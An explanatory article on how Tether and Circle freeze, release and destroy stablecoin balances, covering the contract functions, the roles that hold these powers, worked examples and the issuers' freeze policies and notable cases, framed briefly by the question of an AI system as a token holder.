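# How stablecoin issuers freeze tokens, and what that means for an AI that holds them

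## What a dollar stablecoin is and why its issuer can stop it

A stablecoin is a blockchain token that a company, called the issuer, creates and promises to keep worth one unit of an ordinary currency. The two largest track the US dollar. Tether, now based in El Salvador, launched USDT in 2014, and the American company Circle launched USDC in September 2018. People use the tokens mostly to trade other cryptocurrencies and to send money abroad, since transfers work at any hour and need no bank at either end.

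Tether and Circle can also freeze their tokens at any address on a blockchain where they issue them. The frozen tokens cannot be moved from that address, and the company does not need the holder's consent, password or key to freeze them.

### One payment of 100 USDT

Suppose Ana owes Ben a hundred dollars and pays him in USDT on Ethereum, one of the blockchains where Tether issues the token. A blockchain is a ledger, and thousands of computers each keep a copy of it. They add entries in batches, called blocks, under rules they share, so no single company runs it. Ana appears in the ledger as an address, which on Ethereum is a string of 42 characters starting with "0x". The address doesn't include her name, but anyone who knows it can look up what it holds and every payment it has made.

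Ana's wallet software calculated her address from a private key, a very large secret number that it chose at random. Working out the key from the address is practically impossible. To pay Ben, the software writes a short instruction to move 100 USDT from her address to his and uses the key to compute a signature. Anyone can check the signature against Ana's address, but only someone with the key could have produced it. The key never leaves her device. A thief who copied it could sign payments too, and the network could not distinguish the thief's signatures from hers.

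The signed instruction goes to USDT's token contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that keeps a table of addresses and their balances and enforces the rules for moving tokens. Tether put the program there, and Ethereum's computers run it. The table counts USDT in millionths, so Ana's hundred dollars appear as 100,000,000. Once her instruction enters a block, the program subtracts that number from her row and adds it to Ben's. She pays the network a small fee in ether, Ethereum's own currency. Ben's wallet shows 100 USDT because his row in Tether's table has changed, not because anything has travelled from one place to another.

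Before changing either row, though, the program checks whether Ana's address is on a second list, which Tether maintains. If it is, the transfer fails, even though her signature is valid.

### Dollars in, tokens out

An issuer creates tokens when somebody pays for them. Sacra, a research site for investors, gives the example of an institution that wires $100,000 to Tether's bank account. Tether creates the same amount of USDT and sends it to an address the customer has chosen. To redeem the tokens, the customer returns them, and Tether deletes them and wires the dollars back. In between, the tokens may pass through thousands of owners while Tether invests the $100,000. The assets an issuer holds against its tokens are its reserves, and the issuer receives the income from them. Circle's reserve income was $658 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Block's *Circle reports $865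 million in Q3 revenue and reserve income* (2026).

Tether and Circle invest their reserves differently. On 30 September 2026, Tether had about $191.5 billion in assets against $183.5 billion in liabilities, nearly all of them issued tokens. Cash, short-term deposits and similar holdings, mainly US Treasury bills, made up about 73 percent of the assets. Gold and bitcoin made up another 14 percent, and Tether had lent out about $14 billion against collateral. 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026) collects these figures, which are based on a report by the accounting firm BDO on a single day's balances. Circle keeps most of its reserves in a government money market fund that BlackRock manages and the rest in separate bank accounts, according to the blockchain data vendor DIA.

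Holders have had reason to worry about reserves. In 2021 a US regulator fined Tether $41 million for misleading customers about its backing. The regulator found that Tether had held full reserves on only 27.6 percent of the days it examined between 2016 and 2018. Tether announced in August 2026 that KPMG had given its 2025 accounts a clean audit opinion. In March 2023 Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was held at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed, and USDC traded as low as 87 cents before recovering.

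Most holders never redeem their tokens. Circle promises on its *Transparency & stability* page that USDC is "always redeemable 1:1 for US dollars", but holders need a Circle account to redeem it, except in the European Economic Area, where ordinary holders can redeem directly after passing identity checks and a check for asset freezes. Tether's terms are narrower. According to DIA's report on a document Tether filed in El Salvador, the company accepts obligations only toward customers whose identity it has verified and who buy and redeem through its website. Ben, who got his 100 USDT from Ana, is not such a customer, so he can turn them into dollars only by selling them to someone else, usually on an exchange.

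### How much there is, and where

Supply figures differ by source. Tether and Circle publish how many tokens they have issued, while DIA reads the token contracts directly and subtracts the tokens that each issuer has created but still holds in its own wallets.

| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's figure, 30 September 2026 | $183.5 billion | $73.9 billion |
| DIA's count from the contracts, 2 November 2026 | 179.4 billion | at least 71.4 billion |
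| Chain with the largest share in DIA's count | Tron, 51.5% | Ethereum, 62.5% |

The dates are a month apart, so some of the gap may be tokens that customers redeemed in October. Some of it is surely due to different counting methods, since DIA left at least one chain out of its USDC count. By either count, USDT is about two and a half times the size of USDC. Together they make up 86 percent of all dollar stablecoins, according to DIA.

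Almost all USDT is on two blockchains. Tether's own data for 1 October 2026 showed about $92 billion on Tron, a network with a token system much like Ethereum's, about $87 billion on Ethereum and less than $3 billion on any other chain. USDC is spread more widely, and as of June 2026 Circle listed 35 blockchains on which it issued the token directly. Arkham (2026), another data company, found that the largest after Ethereum in March were Solana, with 10.7 percent of the supply, and Base, with 5.5 percent. Circle stopped creating USDC on Tron in February 2024. Each chain has its own token contract, so 100 USDT on Tron and 100 USDT on Ethereum are rows in two different programs, both of which Tether controls.

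### What the private key does not control

The common saying among cryptocurrency holders that whoever has the key has the coins is only partly true of stablecoins, for two reasons.

Ana's key lets her request a change to her own row of the table, but the program's rules determine whether the change goes through, and Tether has kept the power to act on those rules. DIA's reading of the contracts lists functions that let each issuer freeze addresses, pause all transfers, create tokens and replace the program's code. Tether also holds the reserves. A USDT token is worth a dollar because Tether will pay somebody a dollar for it, and the Treasury bills behind that promise belong to Tether, so Ana's key gives her no control over them.

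The table gives the issuer power over people it has never dealt with. If Tether could only refuse redemption, Ben would hardly notice, because he was never going to redeem. He would sell his tokens to a trader, who would sell them to a verified customer, who would redeem them for dollars. A freeze affects Ben directly because it stops him from selling to the trader.

A bank balance is also an entry in someone else's records, and the bank can block it. But a bank knows who its customers are and carries out every payment they make. Tether neither carries out nor approves Ana's payment to Ben, and would learn of it only by reading the blockchain, as anyone can. To stop payments, Tether has to freeze individual addresses, and a freeze does not affect tokens that have already left the address.

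Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. Each network's rules create new coins as a reward for the operators who add blocks, and no company holds dollars to back the coins or owes anybody anything for them. There is also no token contract with an administrator. The ledger itself records balances, and a payment is valid if it is correctly signed and the sender has enough coins.

A network's operators can still interfere with them. In June 2016 a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. A month later, most of the network's operators adopted new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Overriding a key this way took the agreement of most operators and led to a public dispute and a split, whereas Tether and Circle can do it without anyone else's agreement.

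Bitcoin has no issuer, but its price is unsteady. Tether valued its bitcoin at $83,621 apiece at the end of September 2026, and a month later the price had dropped below $77,000. DIA put the typical daily price movement of USDT at less than 0.04% over the three months to early November. Someone who wants to know what a balance will buy next week has a reason to hold USDT, even though Tether can freeze it.

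### Freezing, closing, seizing, destroying

"Frozen" and "seized" are loose words in this field, and they cover events that leave Ana in quite different positions.

If Tether freezes her address, her row in the table still shows 100 USDT. The tokens still count toward the supply, but they cannot leave her address unless Tether takes it off the list. A freeze can last for years. DIA's count still includes 32.3 million USDT on Omni, an early system built on bitcoin's blockchain. Tether froze most of those tokens after a theft in 2017. Freezes can also be large. After thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in 2026, Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to a Reuters report that 品傳媒 cites.

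Now suppose that Ana keeps her USDT at an exchange instead. The exchange holds the tokens at an address of its own, pooled with those of other customers, and it alone has the private key. What Ana has is a line in the exchange's private database. If the exchange closes or locks her account she cannot withdraw, yet nothing on the blockchain has changed and Tether has done nothing. No exchange can do this to a person who keeps her own key. (Pooling is also why the 78 million addresses that hold USDT on Tron, in DIA's count, are not 78 million people. One address may serve a great many customers, and one person may have dozens of addresses.)

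When a court seizes Ana's tokens, it takes away her legal right to them. The judge has no private key and no access to the token contract, so someone else has to carry out the order. Ana can hand over her key, an exchange can send the tokens from its own address, or the issuer can use its powers over the table. An issuer may freeze tokens to carry out a court's order, to hold them in place while a court decides, or with no court involved. The two companies disagree about when a freeze without a court is proper. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, called freezing at a company's own discretion a "moral quandary" and said that Circle acts only at the direction of law enforcement or the courts.

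The furthest step an issuer can take is to destroy tokens by setting the balance of a frozen address to zero. It can then create the same number of new tokens and give them to a victim of theft or to an authority. Issuers also delete tokens at redemption, which looks similar in the ledger, but a redeeming customer hands the tokens back and receives dollars, while the holder of a destroyed balance receives nothing. DIA finds a function that wipes out balances in USDT's contracts and lists none for USDC's.

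Much of the law behind these acts is economic sanctions law, which the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. OFAC's Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List, names the people and organizations whose property Americans must block. Since 2018, some entries have included cryptocurrency addresses.

Ana could have been a piece of software. The token contract checks whether a signature matches an address, and any program that can store a number and do the arithmetic can produce one without a passport or bank account. Tether's list holds addresses, not names, so the entry for a program's address would look exactly like the entry for a thief's. But freezing was designed for people and organizations, who want their money back, have lawyers and are based somewhere. What does the power to freeze mean when the holder is an AI system?

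## How the token contracts freeze, release and destroy a balance

Anyone can read the code that Tether and Circle use to freeze an address. Alchemy, which sells blockchain software tools, hosts a copy of USDT's Ethereum source code, and Circle publishes USDC's.

### Freezing and releasing USDT on Ethereum

The USDT contract consists of functions, which are named operations that a user runs by sending the contract a signed instruction. Ana's payment to Ben ran the function `transfer`, which anyone can run. Ten other functions work only for the owner, an address that Tether controls.

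To freeze Ana's tokens, Tether calls `addBlackList` with her address as the only input. Tether's list, `isBlackListed`, stores true or false for every address. The function only sets Ana's value to true and writes a public notice, called an event, to the blockchain's log. Her balance doesn't change. The function has no input for an amount, so Tether cannot freeze just half of what she holds. It also has no input for a reason or an end date, and the freeze lasts until Tether lifts it.

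Ana notices the freeze when she next tries to pay someone. Before `transfer` changes any balance, it checks that Tether has not paused the whole contract and that the sender is not on the blacklist (`require(!isBlackListed[msg.sender])`). If either check fails, the network cancels the transaction and neither token balance changes, though Ana still pays the network fee. She can still send ether from the same address, and any other token whose contract allows it, because Tether's list has no effect outside Tether's contract.

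Ana can also pay in USDT by approving another address, often that of a trading program, to collect up to a set amount from her. That address then takes the tokens with the function `transferFrom`. The contract also checks here whether Ana is on the list, so a freeze blocks transfers under approvals she gave earlier.

Neither function checks the recipient. Anybody can pay USDT into a frozen address, and the payment goes through like any other.

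Tether unfreezes Ana's address by calling `removeBlackList`, which sets her value back to false and leaves her balance unchanged. She can then spend her 100 USDT and anything that arrived during the freeze. The contract records the release as a separate event, so both the freeze and the release remain permanently in the log.

The contract's programmers named the freezing function's input `_evilUser` and the releasing function's input `_clearedUser`. These names don't affect how the functions run, and the contract can't check whether they describe the user accurately.

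### Destroying a frozen balance

`destroyBlackFunds` also takes one address as its input, and it runs in this order:

1. It stops if the address is not on the blacklist.
2. It reads the address's balance and stores the figure under the name `dirtyFunds`.
3. It sets the balance to zero.
4. It subtracts the same figure from the total supply.
5. It writes an event that records the address and the amount.

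Tether must freeze an address before it can destroy the balance there. Like the freeze function, the destroy function doesn't take an amount, so it destroys the whole balance, and the contract has no function to restore it. The address stays on the blacklist afterwards, and if more USDT arrives there, Tether can run the destroy function again.

Tether is more cautious about destroying tokens than about freezing them, according to BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026), a guide by a blockchain security company. BlockSec says Tether freezes tokens at its own discretion during an investigation, but destroys them only after the case reaches a formal result, such as a court's forfeiture order, a sanctions designation or a victim's claim that Tether has verified. Tether's staff also review the tracing evidence again, since the company could be sued for destroying an innocent person's tokens.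 BlockSec says the wait between freezing and destruction is usually six to eighteen months. The contract doesn't enforce any of these steps, so Tether could technically destroy Ana's balance seconds after freezing it.

### One owner address, several signers

Sources disagree about how many people at Tether it takes to freeze or destroy a balance. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), an investigation by a blockchain data company, attributes both powers to "a single key that Tether holds". BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026) attributes them to a multisig, a wallet that acts only when a set number of its key holders approve.

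The two descriptions are consistent because one concerns the token contract and the other concerns the wallet that owns it. Each owner-only function runs only if the caller's address matches the one owner address recorded in the token contract. The contract requires no second approval, so Bitquery is right to that extent. But the owner address belongs to a separate program, the multisig, which passes on an instruction only after enough of Tether's key holders have signed it. The word "key" is therefore misleading, because a thief who stole one signer's key could not freeze any tokens with it. Collecting the approvals takes time, though, and the holder may move some of the tokens before the freeze takes effect.

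The owner address that controls the blacklist can also create tokens with `issue`, and the code sets no limit on how many. It can delete tokens from its own balance with `redeem`, which is normally the last step when a customer cashes out. It can charge a fee of less than 0.2 percent and less than 50 USDT on each transfer, although the contract started with the fee at zero. It can also transfer its role to another address.

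Tether has two other powers that affect every holder at once. `pause` stops all USDT transfers on Ethereum until Tether runs `unpause`, but Tether can still freeze, destroy and issue tokens. `deprecate` names a new contract, and the old one then forwards payments and balance queries to it. The old contract still checks its own blacklist before it forwards a payment, so replacing the contract would not unfreeze anyone's tokens.

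### How USDC divides the same powers

Circle divides control of its token contract among seven roles, whereas Tether gives it to one owner. According to the documentation published with Circle's code, an address called the blacklister can freeze and release balances but do nothing else. The pauser can stop the whole contract. Minters create and delete tokens, and each has an allowance that limits how many it can create before Circle renews the allowance. A master minter appoints the minters and sets their allowances. An owner can reassign all of these roles, an admin can replace the contract's code, and a rescuer can retrieve tokens sent to the contract's own address by mistake.

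Circle controls all seven addresses. Dividing the powers among them protects Circle, and indirectly its customers, from the loss of a single key, but it doesn't protect Ana from Circle. A thief who took over the blacklister's address could freeze balances but not create USDC. With USDT's owner address, a thief could both freeze balances and create USDT, which is a good reason to require several signers for that address.

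A frozen USDC address cannot send or receive USDC, because the contract checks both parties to a transfer and cancels it if either is on its list of frozen addresses. It makes the same checks when a holder signs a payment for someone else to submit, which USDC allows so that the holder does not need ether for the fee.

The current version has a second safeguard in how it stores balances. Its source file, Circle's *FiatToken V2.2* (2023), gives each address one number of 256 binary digits. The first digit is the freeze mark, and the other 255 hold the balance. Freezing Ana changes the first digit from 0 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The routine that writes new balances will not change a number that starts with 1, so her balance cannot change while the mark is there.

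That routine would block Circle as well. A minter can destroy only its own tokens, and it can't do that if Circle has frozen its address. The rescuer can move only tokens held at the contract's own address. No function in this version can remove a frozen balance, which agrees with DIA's reading of the contracts.

This limit holds only as long as Circle keeps the present code. The USDC address is a proxy, a small program that holds the balances and runs code stored elsewhere. The admin can point the proxy to different code with one instruction, leaving every balance unchanged. The new code could include a function like Tether's `destroyBlackFunds`, and holders would not have to consent. BlockSec expects licensing rules to push Circle and other issuers toward building such a function.

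Pausing USDC works much like pausing USDT but blocks slightly more. While USDC is paused, nobody can transfer, create or delete tokens, and Circle cannot add minters. Circle can still freeze and release addresses, remove minters, reassign roles and replace the code. It says it may need those powers to fix the problem that caused the pause. Circle reserves pausing for serious bugs and stolen keys.

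### Tron and Solana

On Tron, USDT's contract has the same three functions for freezing, releasing and destroying balances, and its owner is also a multisig. BlockSec found that in most weeks of 2026, between 85 and 97 percent of Tether's destructions took place on Tron. Frozen addresses there still receive payments, as on Ethereum.

Issuers on Solana use a shared program for moving tokens instead of each writing their own rules. A holder keeps each kind of token in a separate token account, and the program moves tokens between these accounts. When an issuer sets up a token, it can name an address as the freeze authority, which can freeze a token account or "thaw" it again. Helius, a company that runs Solana infrastructure, explains this with USDC as its example. A separate mint authority creates new tokens. Freezing is part of the shared program, so it works the same way for USDT as for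 USDC.

In May 2025, Circle froze two addresses linked to LIBRA, a speculative token whose price had collapsed that February. The addresses held 44.59 million and 13.06 million USDC, according to Arkham's *Circle Freezes $57M of LIBRA's USDC* (2025).

### One million USDT, from freeze to reissue

Suppose a thief takes 1,000,000 USDT from Carla and keeps it at an Ethereum address that holds nothing else. Tether freezes the address. Ben, who doesn't know about the theft, then pays the thief 50,000 USDT for a car. Later Tether destroys the balance and reissues the same number of tokens. The table starts from a total supply of 87 billion, roughly the amount on Ethereum in October 2026, and leaves out all other activity.

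| Step | Thief's address | Ben | Tether's owner address | Carla | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 87,000,000,000 |
| Tether runs `addBlackList` | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 87,000,000,000 |
| Ben pays for the car | 1,050,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87,000,000,000 |
| Tether runs `destroyBlackFunds` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86,998,950,000 |
| Tether runs `issue` for 1,050,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,050,000 | 0 | 87,000,000,000 |
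| Tether transfers 1,000,000 to Carla | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 87,000,000,000 |

Carla never gets her original tokens back. The contract has no function that moves a frozen balance to someone else, so Tether has to delete the old tokens and make new ones. `issue` has no input for a recipient and always credits the owner, so the owner then sends the new tokens to Carla in an ordinary transfer.

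Tether destroyed Ben's 50,000 USDT along with the thief's million because it can only destroy a whole balance. In the table, Tether has reissued Ben's share but still holds it, and nothing in the code requires Tether to pay him. Tether could also have issued only 1,000,000 new tokens. The total supply would then have ended 50,000 lower, and the $50,000 backing Ben's tokens would have stayed in Tether's reserves with no token redeemable for it.

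The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever Tether destroys a balance. As Bitquery points out, deleting tokens doesn't reduce the reserves that back them. Until Tether issues replacements, it has the same assets and owes less against them.

The blockchain doesn't show whether an issuer replaces the tokens it destroys, because each function writes its own event and no event refers to any other. On 18 June 2025, Tether destroyed just under $196 million of USDT in 24 seconds. It issued a billion new USDT the same day, which Bitquery takes to be routine business rather than a replacement. To establish that a particular victim got money back, somebody has to match the destruction, the issue and the transfer with documents from the case. BlockSec's guide therefore cautions that figures for destroyed USDT don't show how much Tether later reissued and distributed. It also calls destruction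 a means of recovery rather than a punishment, but those figures can't support that claim either.

With USDC, the outcome would differ from the table starting at the third row. Ben's payment would fail and he would keep his 50,000 tokens. The thief's balance would stay at 1,000,000 for as long as the freeze lasted, because the current code cannot remove frozen tokens.

Circle would then have no simple way to repay Carla. It could create 1,000,000 new USDC for her, but the frozen million would still count toward the supply, so Circle would need another million dollars in reserve to keep every token backed. It could also install new code that destroys balances. Or, if the police had the thief's private key, Circle could release the address and let them send the tokens to Carla.

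### Money paid into frozen addresses

People often pay money into frozen USDT addresses, as Ben did. Up to 12 August 2026, Bitquery counted $918 million of such payments:

| | Paid in after the freeze | Addresses that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $155.4 million | 606 of 2,914 |
| Tron | $762.7 million | 2,306 of 7,148 |
| Both | $918.1 million | 2,912 of 10,062 |

Almost three in ten of these addresses received payments after Tether froze them. FreezeCheck counted $104.2 million in such payments on Tron in one year. By Bitquery's count, they made up only 1.44 percent of all the money the addresses ever received on Ethereum and 0.31 percent on Tron, but many of the addresses had handled very large sums before the freeze.

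Bitquery also found that frozen addresses had often dealt with one another, so some of the $918 million may have come from associates of the frozen holders rather than from strangers like Ben. The total does not distinguish between the two.

Anyone can check whether Tether has frozen an address by calling the contract's public function `getBlackListStatus` or using BlockSec's free website. Bitquery therefore goes too far when it writes that the payers had no signal on the blockchain that the address could not send. But Ben gets no warning unless he checks, and his wallet correctly shows the payment as completed. Bitquery also goes too far in calling the money unrecoverable. If Tether releases the address, the holder can spend the money or send it back. Tether can also destroy the balance and reissue Ben's part to him. Ben cannot make either of these happen himself.

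Tether runs a recovery service for tokens sent to the wrong place. It accepts requests above $1,000, charges up to 10 percent of the amount with a minimum of $1,000, and decides each case at its sole discretion. But Tether refers cases involving theft, scams or the police to another department, and BlockSec cautions against assuming that the service's terms apply to frozen funds. If Ben paid a thief, the service may well not cover him.

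### When many people share the frozen address

Some addresses on Ethereum belong to programs and have no private key. Such a program holds tokens and pays them out according to its own rules, often on behalf of thousands of people. It has one row in the USDT contract's table, just as Ana does.

A trading pool is a program that holds users' deposits of two or more tokens and lets other people trade one token for another against those deposits. The pool records each depositor's share in its own table. USDT's contract has no record of these shares, so Tether cannot freeze one depositor's USDT without freezing all the USDT at the pool's address. If a thief deposits stolen USDT, Tether must either leave it in circulation or freeze everyone's.

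Suppose ten depositors each have a $1 million claim on a pool that holds 5 million USDT and 5 million of another dollar token. One depositor is a thief, and Tether freezes the pool. All ten, including the thief, now have a strong reason to withdraw the other token as fast as they can. If the pool paid one dollar for each dollar claimed, five depositors would recover their full claims and the other five would be left with claims on frozen USDT.

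Real pools spread the losses differently, but the order in which people withdraw still matters. A pool's pricing formula gives worse terms as one of its tokens runs low, so people who leave early lose a little and those who leave late lose most of what they had. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of traditional finance with finance run by blockchain programs, calls this a "bank run". Qin, Zhou and colleagues worked this out from the pools' rules and did not observe a run. They note that a bank in trouble may close its doors, whereas the program keeps paying at ever worse rates.

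A freeze also blocks the usual remedy for such a shortage. When the other token runs low, the pool's USDT becomes cheap, and traders would normally buy it with the scarce token, which would refill the pool. But a frozen pool cannot deliver any USDT, so nobody can buy it.

Some pools let depositors withdraw only both tokens together, and in those pools even a quick depositor would get nothing. The USDT transfer would fail, and because a blockchain transaction either succeeds completely or has no effect, the transfer of the other token would fail too.

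Through bridges, a freeze can also affect people on other blockchains. A bridge lets people use a token on a blockchain where its issuer has not issued it. For example, a bridge contract locks up USDT on Ethereum, and a partner program on a second blockchain issues stand-in tokens that holders can exchange for the locked USDT. If Tether freezes the bridge's Ethereum address, the stand-ins lose their backing, though their holders may never have used Ethereum. A freeze in March 2026 affected one bridge contract.

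Exchanges also pool their customers' tokens, but if Tether freezes one of an exchange's addresses, the exchange can pay customers from its other addresses or its own money and dispute the freeze with Tether later. A pool or a bridge can't do this because it has only what its address holds.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, sort emergency powers on blockchains into five levels by how much each one stops, from a whole network down to a single account. They place the blacklists of Tether and Circle at the narrowest level and reason that narrower measures generally disturb fewer uninvolved people. That is true of Ana's address, but blacklisting a pool's address can freeze the money of everyone who deposited in it.

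The same paper lists a real case from August 2022, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service whose programs pooled deposits from many users so that outsiders could not trace which payment came from whom. Circle blocked the service's addresses, which froze about $75,000 of USDC. Anyone who had deposited that USDC lost the use of it, whatever its origin. Schwartz (2022) reports in *Tether ignores Treasury’s sanction of Tornado Cash* that Tether did not block the addresses and warned that freezing some accounts could be "reckless".

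## What makes Tether and Circle freeze an address

The code of USDT and USDC lets each issuer freeze any address for any reason. Only the law and the companies' own rules limit when they do so. Tether will freeze an address at a police officer's request or on its own judgment, while Circle normally waits for a legal order. Critics accuse both companies of freezing too few addresses and acting too slowly.

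### How an address gets onto Tether's list

Tether's terms let it freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether considers it prudent, according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper on the website of a Hong Kong fintech platform. A holder would find it hard to contest a freeze that Tether considered prudent. In practice, Tether blacklists an address because of a law enforcement request, a match with the SDN List or its own monitoring.

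Suppose Carla reports her stolen million to the police, and a detective traces it to an address. The detective can ask Tether for a freeze straight away, and Tether grants some such requests without a court order, according to *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Tether (2026) claimed in April that it worked with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries and had supported more than 2,300 cases, slightly over half of them tied to American agencies. By November, its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, put the count at over 360 agencies in 73 countries, according to Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster*.

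These are all Tether's own figures, and they don't show how often it refused. In June 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, the leading Democrat on the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, asked Tether whether it had ever declined to blacklist an address that it had reason to connect with illicit finance (*Blumenthal Probes Tether On Its Role in Iranian Shadow Banking*).

Since December 2023, Tether's policy has been to freeze addresses on the SDN List. It made the decision on 1 December and announced it on 9 December (Tether 2023). Until then it had enforced sanctions only against wallets on its own platform, which people like Ana and Ben never use. The new policy extended to everyone else who holds USDT, and it covered addresses that OFAC had already listed as well as new ones. Tether called the policy "voluntary", which led Blumenthal to ask whether the company believed that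 US law required it to comply.

Anyone can check this part of Tether's record, because OFAC's list and the blacklist are both public. This is harder when a listed organization also uses addresses that OFAC has not published. On 2 June 2026 OFAC sanctioned four Iranian exchanges, Nobitex, Wallex, Bitpin and Ramzinex, and Blumenthal asked whether Tether had frozen all the USDT in wallets associated with them. Before Tether could do that, somebody would have to work out which addresses each exchange controls, a process called attribution. Much of the dispute about freezing is about how good an attribution has to be before an issuer acts on it.

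Tether also says that it monitors the blockchains in real time, but it gives no reasons for individual freezes, so outsiders cannot tell which ones began with its own analysts. BlockSec considers monitoring the largest source of freezes. It may be right, but it infers this from counts, which don't prove it. If an address is neither on the SDN List nor in any published case, Tether may have frozen it because of its own monitoring or because of an unpublished police request. If Tether's 2,300 cases averaged between four and five addresses each, requests alone would account for every frozen address in Bitquery's count, and a single thief can easily use that many.

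### The T3 Financial Crime Unit and its successor

In September 2024 Tether set up the T3 Financial Crime Unit with Tron and TRM Labs. TRM Labs traced payments on the blockchain, Tron supplied information about its network, and Tether froze the addresses. The partners hoped to shorten the time between an investigator finding an address and the company freezing it.

Tether said T3 had frozen more than $450 million by May 2026. TRM Labs described freezes within 24 hours of a request from law enforcement, some of them in emergencies involving violent crime. But according to Coin Insider, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the partnership in reporting that the unit shut down in late August amid slow responses and poor coordination. Both accounts can be true, since TRM Labs had good reason to write about its quickest cases. A freeze within 24 hours of a request can also come several days after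 a theft, because the victim first has to notice the theft and the police have to trace the tokens.

T3's replacement, the Digital Crime Task Force, started on 12 November 2026, with the tracing company Chainalysis in place of TRM Labs. Police agencies can send tips and freeze requests directly to the task force. Its priorities include investment and romance scams, terrorist financing and North Korean hacking. Ardoino said that "waiting for a victim to report a crime is no longer good enough", which suggests that he wants more freezes to begin with monitoring. The partners announced no target for how soon to freeze suspicious money after detecting it, and no schedule for publishing results, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the task force works better than T3 did.

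### Circle's policy and its terms

Circle calls a freeze "access denial". In the 2024 version of its access denial policy, Circle promises not to block any individual address, with two exceptions.

One exception lets Circle block an address if it decides, in its sole discretion, that failing to do so would threaten "the security, integrity, or reliability" of USDC's network. Circle gives the example of a thief who steals one of its keys for creating USDC and uses it to create unbacked tokens. The other exception is that Circle will block an address to comply with a law, a regulation or a legal order from a US authority, a US court or another government body with jurisdiction over it. The newer wording refers to US or French authorities, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*.

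Under its policy, Circle also reserves the right to object to an order if the address holds many people's money, as a trading pool or an exchange does, and Circle reasonably concludes that the freeze would threaten USDC. Circle may lift a freeze after the authority formally confirms that the order no longer applies, or after a security incident has passed. A holder who convinces Circle of her innocence therefore gains little under the policy unless she also convinces the court.

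The policy is narrower than the USDC terms, in which Circle reserves the right to block addresses that it judges, at its own discretion, to be connected with illegal activity. No court or police officer needs to be involved. Through the policy, Circle in effect announces that it will leave most of this discretion unused. This matters for the argument over stolen funds because Circle chose this restraint and could change it.

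Orders can also come from private lawsuits. Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* describes a 2026 civil case in which Circle froze 16 wallets, then released one after a public backlash. Circle did not explain the release. If it followed its policy, someone with authority over the order must have confirmed that the order no longer covered that wallet.

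### Tornado Cash in 2022

When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, the two issuers responded in opposite ways. Centre, the consortium then behind USDC, blocked the service's addresses, and Circle cut its own customers' accounts off from them. Circle complied reluctantly, because the addresses were on the sanctions list. It called the sanctions a major turning point, since the government had in effect banned the use of a piece of open-source software that probably had lawful users too.

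Tether, however, announced that it would not freeze the addresses unless US law enforcement explicitly directed it to, according to Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC*. Its warning about reckless freezes concerned what it called secondary market addresses, which belonged to people who had never dealt with Tether directly.

In 2022 Circle looked strict and Tether lax, but by 2026 Circle's critics were citing Tether as the example to follow. Both companies had been fairly consistent. Circle acted in 2022 because a sanctions listing is legally binding, while Tether didn't because nobody had sent it a request. When money is stolen, the police can send a request within hours, which is often enough for Tether to freeze an address. Circle waits for a legal order, which takes longer.

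Tether closed its side of this gap with its December 2023 policy. The number of addresses it froze in that first sweep is uncertain. *Tether Takes 'Proactive Steps' to Follow Sanctions Rules; Freezes 41 Crypto Wallets* (Shome, 2023) repeats CoinDesk's figure of 41. Using blockchain data, Blockworks reports 161, some with links to Tornado Cash. The higher figure may cover a longer period or include freezes unrelated to the sanctions list.

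### The Iranian freezes of 2026

On 23 April 2026 Tether announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses after several US authorities shared information with it. Both addresses were on Tron, one holding about $212.9 million and the other $131.3 million. Tether did not say whose they were, but OFAC tied them to Iran's central bank, to the Qods Force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and to Hezbollah, according to Coin Insider's *Tether Freezes $344M at US Request*.

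Ardoino said at the time that Tether works to stop funds before they can move, but these funds had barely moved in five years. TRM Labs found that the two addresses had received roughly $370 million through nearly 1,000 deposits since March 2021, and that one of them had never sent anything. At most about $26 million can have left. The freeze is good evidence that Tether can lock up a very large sum once somebody has identified the holder, but it is little evidence of whether Tether could freeze tokens while their holder was actively spending them.

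Chainalysis supplied part of the evidence linking the two addresses to the IRGC. It said in BeInCrypto's *US Officials Freeze $344 Million in Tether’s USDT Linked to Iran* that the addresses, when active, behaved like other known IRGC addresses, with single transfers of tens of millions of dollars. Such evidence makes IRGC ownership likely but doesn't prove it. The authorities may have had better evidence that they didn't make public.

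In July Tether froze four more addresses on Tron that held a combined $131 million in USDT. Specter, an analyst who follows blockchain transactions, reported the freeze minutes before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted about new measures against Iran, according to The Block's *US Treasury freezes over $130 million tied to Iran-linked crypto wallets*. Specter linked the addresses to the IRGC and Iran's central bank and noted that most of the money had come from a payment company, DTC Pay, and an exchange, Bitso. He did not yet know why Tether had acted.

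The timing suggests that the Treasury had warned Tether in advance, which would be sensible because a public listing would prompt the holder to move the money at once. If so, a freeze can both respond to a request and match the SDN List, so Tether's freezes can't always be sorted by a single cause.

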